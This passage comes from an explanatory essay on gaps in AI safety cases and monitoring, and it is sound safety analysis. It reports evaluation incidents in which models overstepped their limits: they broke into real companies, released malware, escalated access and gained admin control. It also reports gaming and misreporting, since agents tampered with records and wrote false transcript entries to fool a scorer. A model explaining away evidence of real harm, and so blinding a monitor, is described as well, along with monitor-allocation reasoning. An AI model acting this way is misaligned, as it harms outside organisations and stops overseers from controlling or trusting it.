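Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it was able to have Claude Sonnet 5 go back and check every message a person had sent during the eleven months. Of the 1,197 transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged as high-risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and potentially harmful uses.

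Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it thought an attacker would need sustained help over weeks. This is plausible, since very few people want to build a biological weapon and nearly all the contractors were presumably just doing their jobs. But the review is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears from the numbers.

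A red-teamer with bad intentions would write much the same messages as an honest one, so staff might not be able to tell them apart by reading the transcripts. The sample was also small. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, and a malicious person had produced ten of the 378, there would be a 43 percent chance that staff read none of those ten.

An attacker could also get sustained help through many short conversations. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, which is easily enough. Anthropic argues for keeping data longer because work on a biological weapon may involve a suspicious series of requests, none of which looks harmful alone. Reviewers who judged transcripts one at a time could miss such a series. thezvi also doubts that an attacker needs sustained help, because one conversation might be enough for somebody stuck on one problem.

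### The correction to February's rating

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off. It now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August it revised the report's rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types from "very low" to "low".

The February report therefore rested on an unstated assumption that nobody would seek dangerous help through the platforms, or that it would not matter if they did. When Anthropic effectively ran the negation test on this assumption, six months late, the rating changed, which shows that the rating had depended on it. The case of the contractors who obtained the unauthorised key also shows that some people with platform access were looking for ways to misuse it, though there is no sign that they were interested in weapons.

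Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is reasonable and applies beyond biological weapons. If one setting can disable a safeguard and its log for eleven months at a company that puts so much effort into monitoring, other safety arguments should allow for a fair chance of the same thing happening.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that developers never let one switch control both a safeguard and the record of what that safeguard does. If the bank has to turn off its review gate for an hour, the log should keep running and show which changes went through. Separate switches would prevent a single mistake from both causing the problem and hiding it, though such gaps could still occur because a log can fail by itself.

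Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The other developers may have no such gaps or may not have found them.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people who used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government to study major incidents, published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

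The US State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written a rule to search a log of who had opened which emails, and in June the rule produced several alerts. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been mistaken for normal use, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft. By then the intruders had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

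Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. Other customers had no comparable record to search, even if their staff were equally skilled, so seeing no sign of an intrusion in June was almost no evidence that they had avoided one.

The intruders had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to pass as legitimate users. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and assumed it was no longer a danger. When the board published its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. It had said in 2023 that, because of its retention policies, it no longer had logs that could confirm its leading theory. These missing logs were a separate gap from the records that many customers never received.

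Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to give more customers detailed logs at no extra charge, and to keep standard audit logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. These changes help with recording and storing events. Customers still need someone to write alert rules and to take an alert seriously after several false ones.

### Do US agencies keep the logs they are supposed to?

In August 2021 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies which events to log, and generally required them to keep the logs readily searchable for 12 months and then store them for another 18. The instructions set out four tiers of logging, from "not effective" to "advanced", and gave agencies two years to reach the top one.

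The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 of them in *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). As of August 2023, when the two-year period ended, three agencies had reached the advanced tier, three were at the basic tier and 17 were still "not effective", meaning they had not fully met the requirements even for their most critical logs. Agencies told the auditors that they lacked staff and had technical difficulties with logging.

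These figures are more than three years old, and agencies may well have improved since. An agency can also miss the requirements with every important log switched on. Even so, 20 of 23 agencies missed a deadline they had known about for two years, so the bank's 10 percent chance of a silent logging failure doesn't look especially pessimistic.

### Log4Shell

More logging also means more software that can have flaws. Many Java programs keep their logs with a library called Log4j. In 2013 its developers accepted a feature that could make the library act on some of the text it recorded. This created a flaw, later named Log4Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a computer by getting it to log certain text. Programmers had reasonably assumed that logging text was harmless, so they passed text from strangers straight to the library.

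The flaw went unreported for eight years. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found it and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, in November 2021. Apache released a corrected version in December, then further versions as people found related problems. But Log4j was built into so many other products that many organisations didn't know whether they had it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

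The new log on the test server therefore belongs on the bank's list of pathways. The agent writes much of the text that the log records, and the logging software may have access to systems that the agent can't reach directly. The bank can limit that access and keep the software up to date. It should still keep the log, because without it the test server would be unmonitored again.

The board found that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted. It also noted that many organisations did not collect information about such attacks, and that reporting them was largely voluntary.

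## Test environments, build systems and other support tools

Auxiliary systems support the main system. They include logging, test environments, package repositories, contractor platforms and build tools, which turn source code into a finished program. Many need wide access to do their work, and an intruder who controls one may gain that access. Yet a safety argument can easily describe the main system in detail and cover these systems in only a sentence, or omit them.

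### Why nobody looks

Suppose a developer at the bank set up the test server four years ago for a project that has since ended, then moved to another team. The payments team uses the server and believes the infrastructure team looks after it. The infrastructure team keeps it running but has never read the nightly script. Either team would probably have spotted the problem if it had thought the server was its responsibility.

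A mistake in the script that connects a test server to the live system matters even if the payments stored on the server are made up, but the word "test" leads people to expect that mistakes there won't matter. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that security exercises may likewise seem low-risk when every company in them is fictional. The label "internal" has a similar effect because people take it to mean that outsiders can't get in.

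The live system accepts the copied settings because they come from another of the bank's own machines. This was reasonable when only a few engineers could write to the test server. Once the agent also had write access, the live system would accept settings the agent had written, but nobody reviewed the live system because nobody had changed it.

If an outside vendor ran the test server, the bank might assume that the vendor had checked the script, while the vendor assumed that the bank wanted it there. A contract can require an "isolated" environment without either company testing whether it is isolated.

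Testing also tends to focus on the product. The bank's red team attacked the review gate because the gate protects the software that customers use. AI developers likewise put much of their testing effort into the version of a model they are about to release, with its safeguards on. But they often switch some safeguards off during evaluations to measure what the model can do. The test environment then contains a less restrained model than most customers use, so the environment needs stronger containment than the product does.

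### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Human attackers found these gaps long before AI agents did. Intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network management software. They added malicious code to Orion updates during the build, so checking the source code would not have revealed it. Customers trusted the updates because they came from SolarWinds, and about 18,000 received the affected updates from March 2020 onwards. The security company FireEye discovered the malicious code that December while investigating an intrusion into its own network. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

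XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most Linux distributions. For years it depended largely on one volunteer. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions, became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden back door. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door about five weeks later, after noticing that logins took half a second longer than they should. Linux distributors went back to earlier versions, and most had not yet included the affected ones in their stable releases.

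Both attackers evidently chose an auxiliary system on purpose, but the lack of scrutiny may have been only part of the reason. A build system or a widely used library also gives an attacker access to thousands of organisations at once.

### Anthropic's offline evaluations

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well the model can attack computer systems. In one common exercise, the model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's machine. An outside company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, and both companies believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

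Anthropic began checking its evaluation runs for similar incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 released malware that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

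Six of the runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have had about a 47 percent chance. Testing the connection before the evaluations began would have been far more reliable, because the connection was open whether or not a model did any harm with it.

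For the review, Anthropic used AI agents to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but the agents missed a set of them. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR to examine. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, in January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September.

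Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first selected 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This search is much better evidence than the July review, mainly because Anthropic no longer had to guess correctly which evaluations could reach the internet. Finding all four known incidents was also a useful check, but a search that detects only half of incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding all four, and the people who designed this one already knew what those four looked like. The first stage could also have dropped an incident whose transcript showed no obvious sign of internet access.

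### The September revision

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat the real systems they met as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

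The main evidence for the change came from the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed other copies of the model each output from the run without the preceding context, and the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1 percent as real. The researchers also restarted the run at chosen points with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one of these points, this raised the share of replies in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It reliably abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of trials.

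July's most encouraging result also weakened. Anthropic had noted with cautious optimism that the newest of the three models stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. When researchers restarted that run, the model usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The two explanations have different consequences for a safety case. If the only fault was an open connection, closing it solves the problem. If the model also tends to explain away evidence that it is doing harm, that tendency will be present in every other environment where it works. It can also make monitoring less effective. When Anthropic ran its existing offline monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged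 about half of the actions.

### What the security work had missed

In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to improve its security, and moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. As a result, its computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default, a precaution that the Irregular exercises lacked. In its August account, Anthropic admitted that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. As with the human-feedback platforms, where classifiers were off for eleven months, Anthropic had safeguards but had not applied them to a place that few people thought of as part of the system.

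Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, moved the riskiest into stronger isolation, and added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. They should check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved, because models facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way round it. Prompts should also say "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. This small change is an improvement because, unlike the old wording, the instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

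Sealing the environment doesn't help when testers want the model to be online. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got round limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier incidents. These cases are consistent with its September search, which had ruled out only incidents of similar or worse severity.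 Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

METR agreed to investigate all four of the earlier incidents independently. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, could be extended, covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in mid-October that METR's researchers had the same level of access as Anthropic's employees, but reported no findings. The arrangement had already proved useful, since Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing transcripts for METR.

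### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review began in a package repository, an internal store of software that OpenAI's agents could install from. OpenAI provided the repository partly so that the agents would not need to contact the internet directly, and expected it to keep them inside their test environments. But agents used it as their main way out. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

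Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were looking for ways to cheat on it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that the company had several earlier chances to intervene:

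| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The repository stayed in use |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository for messages and to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
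| 4–5 July | The repository failed under heavy use, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity connected with the repository | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation, and linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day |

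Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The companies linked the intrusion to the agents when OpenAI found login credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them. This was nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the repository.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June decision is the hardest to defend, because responders had already worked out what the agents were doing with the repository. They may have been less alarmed because ExploitGym is a hacking test, where some activity that looks like hacking is normal. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident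 response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

The July repair fixed the flaw that responders had found, but the agents could still reach the repository, which could still reach other systems. Agents were on the internet again within about a day of the evaluations restarting.

OpenAI has since removed the repository from that research environment and added two independent layers of network control. It had mostly monitored models' written reasoning during internal coding work, and now also monitors it during training and evaluations of its frontier models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also specifying who has the authority to stop an evaluation.

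OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably true, though an incident is easier to catch once you know what happened. But people decided to let the run continue after the June alert, two weeks before the breach, so the 30-minute rule and the clearer authority to stop a run may matter more than the better monitor.

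### What these cases are evidence for

The cases are strong evidence of gaps in coverage, the share of pathways or activity that safeguards and monitoring reach. They also show that capable organisations can be wrong about basic facts of their test environments. Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that the exercises were offline. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a service that did. A safety case that assumed either environment was isolated from the internet would have been wrong whatever the model's preferences were.

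These incidents are much weaker evidence about how often such things happen. The models had been told to attack something as part of a test, and they ran without the safeguards that developers add for customers. Some of the tests were also impossible to complete. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its released models would have blocked its first three incidents. The number of known incidents also depends on who has searched, and Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had made an announcement.

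The long-running incidents turned up in unwatched places, but that doesn't show that models prefer those places. Suppose the bank's agent doesn't care about monitoring, and makes half its harmful attempts at the review gate and half through the test server. Reviewers catch 95 percent of the attempts at the gate, while spot checks catch 10 percent of those on the server. About 95 percent of the attempts that escape detection will then have gone through the test server. When somebody later discovers them, it will look as though the agent had sought out the route with less monitoring.

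To show that a model chose a target because it was unmonitored, researchers would need to give the model two equally useful routes, tell it which one they were monitoring, and see whether its choice changed when they monitored the other route instead. No such comparison accompanied either company's incident.

### Did Anthropic's models look for an unwatched target?

Anthropic reported no evidence that its models had tried to evade oversight or had any goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, though its assessment of the fourth is only preliminary. The known facts fit a simpler explanation: the models had prompts to break into something, an open connection, and no instructions about which systems were off limits.

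Anthropic relied heavily on the models' written reasoning for this finding, and it had just learned to be more careful with that kind of evidence. A model that picked a route because nobody was watching might not write that down. But the models' behaviour also supports the finding, because it would be a strange way to avoid attention. They worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, never tried to hide what they had done, and in one case released software where anybody could inspect it.

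One result suggests that Mythos 5 answered differently depending on who it expected to read the answer. When researchers paused the run and asked whether its actions might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time. This rose to 27 percent when they described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. This is a concern for developers, but it is about what the model would admit and isn't evidence that monitoring affected where it acted.

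### Did OpenAI's?

The OpenAI case is less clear, because its agents thought a lot about who would check their work. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries.

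The investigators found that the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which they expected to check their transcripts for cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same work, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But a false record can mislead a human reviewer even if it was meant for the scorer. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the false entries in METR's transcripts, unless OpenAI meant only that no agent had altered a log after the system wrote it.

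The repository was one of the few tools the agents had, and many of their tasks were impossible. This is a more ordinary explanation for their interest in it than a lack of monitoring. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents also made no effort to avoid notice, and had already used the repository so heavily in early July that it stopped working.

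Training may also have taught the agents to look there. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were already leaving messages in the repository and using it to reach the internet. In one of the training runs behind that model, agents probed systems outside their task more often over time, and some earned rewards for doing so. If training did have this effect, the model knew where to look in July partly because nobody had closed the gap in May. The bank could have the same problem if it trains its next agent on records of this agent's successful work, because some of that work went through the test server.

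METR's investigators had so much material that they needed AI agents to help analyse it, and they could have missed more skilful tampering. OpenAI set the dates they examined, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI.

The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI was checking them. METR understood that OpenAI had never set up the transcript check the agents were working hard to defeat, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out. Yet they made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which investigators later read in detail. Even an adversary that chooses targets by how closely they are watched has to rely on its own beliefs about the monitoring, and what the defender actually monitors may be a poor guide to those beliefs.

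## Whether a safety case can avoid assuming the adversary's priorities

A developer who can't tell what an adversary knows or prefers can try to write a safety case that doesn't depend on either, usually by assuming that the adversary knows all the defences and will attack wherever they are weakest. This worst-case assumption removes the need to guess the adversary's priorities. But the safety case still needs a list of pathways, limits on what the adversary can do, and estimates of how much harm each could cause.

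### The enemy knows the system

The worst-case position is an old one in cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a system must not depend on keeping its tables, code books or machines secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Many officers would need the code books, so the enemy might capture one in any engagement, even if nobody was disloyal. The correspondents would still keep a secret key, which they could memorise and change.

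Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a weaker cipher was enough, because orders in the field matter for only three or four hours. He replied that some messages matter for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who had broken one message could also read every later one with the same key. Officers could change the key in theory, but he thought it would be wrong to count on this during a long campaign. The same doubt applies to a developer who plans to close each gap once an adversary has found it.

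Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since people must expect an enemy to find out eventually. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023), argues generally that any secret is a potential source of failure, so a security system should have few secrets, all easy to replace. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), noted that many people can review a design that is safe to publish.

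Cryptographers still keep the key from the enemy, and Shannon assumed that the enemy couldn't intercept it on its way to the recipient. Monitoring can have something like a key too. The bank could announce that it reads a random tenth of the agent's work on the test server, as long as the agent can't predict which tenth. The monitoring gaps that Anthropic withheld from its April report are a much worse kind of secret, because Anthropic can't replace them at will and has to close them instead.

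### What the worst case removes

The bank's expected miss rate of 11 percent came from weighting each pathway by the chance that the agent would use it. The worst-case position drops those weights. If $q_i$ is again the chance of use and $d_i$ the chance of detection, then

$$\sum_i q_i\,(1-d_i) \;\le\; \max_i\,(1-d_i)$$

whatever the weights are. If the bank detects at least 80 percent of attempts on every pathway, it will miss no more than 20 percent on average, whatever the agent prefers.

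The bank falls far short of this standard, because it would miss 90 percent of attempts through the test server. Anthropic's monitoring would also fail to meet it, because it caught little of METR's best attack.

The bound covers only the pathways on the list. It also relies on the detection rates holding against an adversary of the assumed skill, and an adversary with no limits could defeat any monitor. Shannon showed that a cipher can do without such limits, staying perfectly secret against an enemy with unlimited time and labour, only if it has at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Most ciphers in everyday use have far fewer, and their users rely on the enemy's limited computing power.

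### Dividing the reviewers' time

A defender preparing for the worst case can still guard some pathways more than others. Suppose the bank is planning its monitoring from scratch. One reviewer works every day, and another works on half of the days, chosen at random. Each can watch one pathway a day and will catch anything that happens on it. The chances of detection on the four pathways can therefore add up to 1.5.

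*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) studies problems of this kind for airport dog patrols in Los Angeles and for US air marshals, who can't cover all of the country's 27,000 domestic flights a day. The attacker in these games knows the odds of meeting a guard but not where the guards will be on a particular day. In the bank example, today's rota is therefore the part that must stay secret.

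The bank wants the largest expected loss from an attempt, $v$, to be as small as possible. Let $L_i$ be the loss if an attempt on pathway $i$ succeeds. The expected loss should be the same on every pathway that the reviewers watch, because otherwise they could lower the maximum by moving time to the pathway where it is highest. This means that $L_i(1-d_i) = v$, or $d_i = 1 - v/L_i$. If the losses are \$10 million, \$6 million, \$4 million and \$2 million, and the reviewers watch the first three pathways, then

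$$\left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right)+\left(1-\frac{v}{6}\right)+\left(1-\frac{v}{4}\right)=1.5$$

which gives $v \approx 2.9$.

| Pathway | Loss if it succeeds ($ million) | Chance of detection | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting code for review | 10 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Changing the build settings | 6 | 0.52 | 2.9 |
| Asking a colleague to run a command | 4 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| Writing to the test server | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

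Nobody watches the test server, which is the right decision if the figures are correct. Even a successful attempt there would cost the bank less than the expected loss from an attempt on any other pathway. Moving a tenth of one reviewer's time to the server would raise the worst case from \$2.9 million to \$3.1 million, and splitting the time equally among all four pathways would raise it to \$6.25 million.

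An unwatched pathway in a safety case isn't necessarily a mistake. The bank only needs to claim that the agent can't do much damage on the test server, not that the agent will overlook it.

### If the bank has the losses wrong

The bank thought misuse of the test server would cost it at most \$2 million, because the payments on the server are fake. But nobody had read the nightly script that copies settings to the live system. Suppose the true loss is \$8 million. The bank's worst case is then also \$8 million, because nobody is watching the server. If the bank had known this, it would have watched the server about half the time, and its worst case would have been \$3.9 million.

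The bank has replaced an assumption about what the agent will target with an assumption about how much the script matters. This is usually an improvement, because an engineer can read the script to find out what it does but can't look up what the agent will choose. However, people are less likely to investigate a system they already believe is unimportant, so if the bank underestimates the script, it is less likely to discover the mistake.

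*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (2013) points out that many worst-case methods prepare for anything the opponent might do but take the figures in the model for granted. Its method allows a range for what the attacker would gain from each target and plans for the worst values in that range. It still assumes that defenders know their own losses.

The bank could use ranges for its losses too. If it thinks the test server could cost it anything from \$2 million to \$8 million, it can plan for \$8 million and keep the worst case at \$3.9 million. This raises the worst case by about \$1 million if the true loss is \$2 million, and lowers it by about \$4.1 million if the true loss is \$8 million. If those are the only two possibilities and the agent always picks the most damaging pathway, the extra caution is worthwhile when the chance of the higher loss exceeds about one in five. But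 this only works if somebody suspects that \$2 million might be too low.

### Can anyone show that a safeguard is unnecessary?

Worst-case reasoning makes it easy to demand more safeguards and hard to remove any. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that this is partly a matter of logic. We know a system is insecure once somebody breaks into it, but we can never observe that it is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet.

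If a safeguard is sufficient to prevent break-ins, no system that has it will ever suffer one, and a single break-in at such a system would disprove this. If the safeguard is necessary, every system without it will eventually suffer a break-in. To disprove that, somebody would have to find a system that lacks the safeguard and will never suffer a break-in, and nobody can identify one.

Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't disprove the claim that passwords must be longer. A new kind of attack can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can justify removing one, so the requirements only grow, sometimes to the point of absurdity. Someone who used a different, reasonably strong random password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember as much information as the first 1,362 decimal places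 of pi. It is also hard to say which advice matters most, and 231 security experts disagreed widely when surveyed.

The worst-case position encourages this ratchet. Herley quotes a popular textbook's rule that "An intruder must be expected to use any available means of penetration", and notes that few people would claim that everything that can happen does happen. If a critic insists that the bank must watch the test server because the agent could use it, a year in which a working log records no misuse won't settle the argument.

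A safety case is easier to test than its critics' claims, because it mainly claims that the safeguards are sufficient, and a failure can disprove that. When a failure could cause serious harm, it would be much better for a red team to find it first.

To test a claim that a safeguard helps, Herley also suggests stating the conditions in which it should make a difference. The bank could let a red team use the test server for a week with spot checks and a week without. If about as many harmful changes reached the live system in both weeks, the checks would have achieved little under those conditions. The bank still wouldn't know whether its agent will ever try to use the server.

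Rare disasters are a harder case. As Herley acknowledges, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, it would probably take several years of data on millions of users to show that a safeguard reduces it. Shipowners shouldn't wait for the equivalent data before fitting lifeboats. Herley is right that these claims are hard to test, but a developer can't keep only the safeguards that have passed a test. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot themselves call it simplistic to treat falsification as the final answer to what counts as science.

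Unnecessary safeguards also differ in how much effort they waste. Herley is most concerned about safeguards that require ongoing effort, such as managing passwords. If the bank removes the agent's write access to the test server unnecessarily, it wastes an afternoon, far less than if it pays people to read the server's logs every week for ten years.

### Working within a budget

The main argument for deciding which threats are realistic is that a defender with a limited budget has to leave some safeguards out, even if nobody can prove them unnecessary.

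In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor criticises the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. Gaynor argues that defenders are doing well if an undetected break-in would cost an attacker more than it is worth, and that with good monitoring, one mistake can expose an attacker. But Gaynor also warns that a defender who underestimates the attackers may analyse a vulnerable system carefully and still conclude that it is secure. Comparing costs is also less reassuring for the bank, because it pays for its agent's labour.

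*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models an attacker who can see all the defences and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker values. An earlier report with the same title (Bier, 2005) explains that, for policy, their results mean it can be best to leave less valuable targets undefended. If there are enough similar targets, it is best not to defend any of them individually, because the chance of an attack on each one becomes tiny while the cost of guarding it stays about the same.

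US security spending in the early 2000s often did the opposite. Congress guaranteed every state a minimum share of terrorism preparedness grants, and a programme for the largest and highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. An official from a rural county in Washington state said, "We're getting stuff we won't use." This looks a lot like Herley's ratchet, although Bier mostly blames politics.

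When there are too many targets to guard, Bier recommends making every attack harder to carry out. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, similarly considers border defences and intelligence work that protect all the sites at once if they succeed. The bank's equivalent is its plan to switch the agent off the first time the gate catches a harmful change, which would also stop further harm through pathways nobody had listed.

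Bier found that the defender in this model does at least as well by announcing its defences as by hiding them, since it could always announce the plan it would have chosen in secret. This supports Kerckhoffs's principle. But a defender who has left valuable targets exposed may do better by keeping quiet, as Anthropic roughly did when it withheld details of its monitoring gaps. Secrecy may also help when defences are indivisible, as with air marshals, who can't be split between flights.

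A defender who knew the attacker's priorities could do better still. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) presents a model in which the defender minimises the attacker's best possible result, even when the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses. Suppose the test server really is worth only \$2 million, and the agent wants to get a change past the reviewers and doesn't care where. The bank could watch the server 33 percent of the time and each other pathway 39 percent. The agent would choose the server, as it would under the worst-case plan, but the bank's expected loss would be \$1.3 million instead of \$2 million.

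If the bank is wrong and the agent wants to do as much damage as possible, the tailored plan has an expected loss of \$6.1 million instead of \$2.9 million. The tailored plan is the better choice only if the bank is more than about 83 percent sure of the agent's priorities.

It is hard to see how the bank could be that sure. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) used experts' rankings to infer what terrorists look for in a target. Terrorism experts have many past attacks to learn from, but nobody has much experience of misaligned agents choosing targets. For now, a realistic threat model is better supported if it assumes limits on what an agent can do, which developers can test, than if it assumes what the agent would prefer.

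### Refusing access by default

The bank can also redesign its systems so that the agent's preferences matter less. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend denying access by default and allowing it only when somebody has explicitly granted it, because in a large system "some objects will be inadequately considered". Nobody at the bank thought about the agent and the test server together, so under default denial the agent would have had no access to the server.

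This makes default denial especially useful for pathways missing from the list, which the worst-case calculation ignores. Default denial also makes mistakes easier to notice. If the bank forgets to allow something the agent needs, the work stops and somebody complains, whereas everything appears to work normally when a bank that allows actions by default forgets to forbid a dangerous one.

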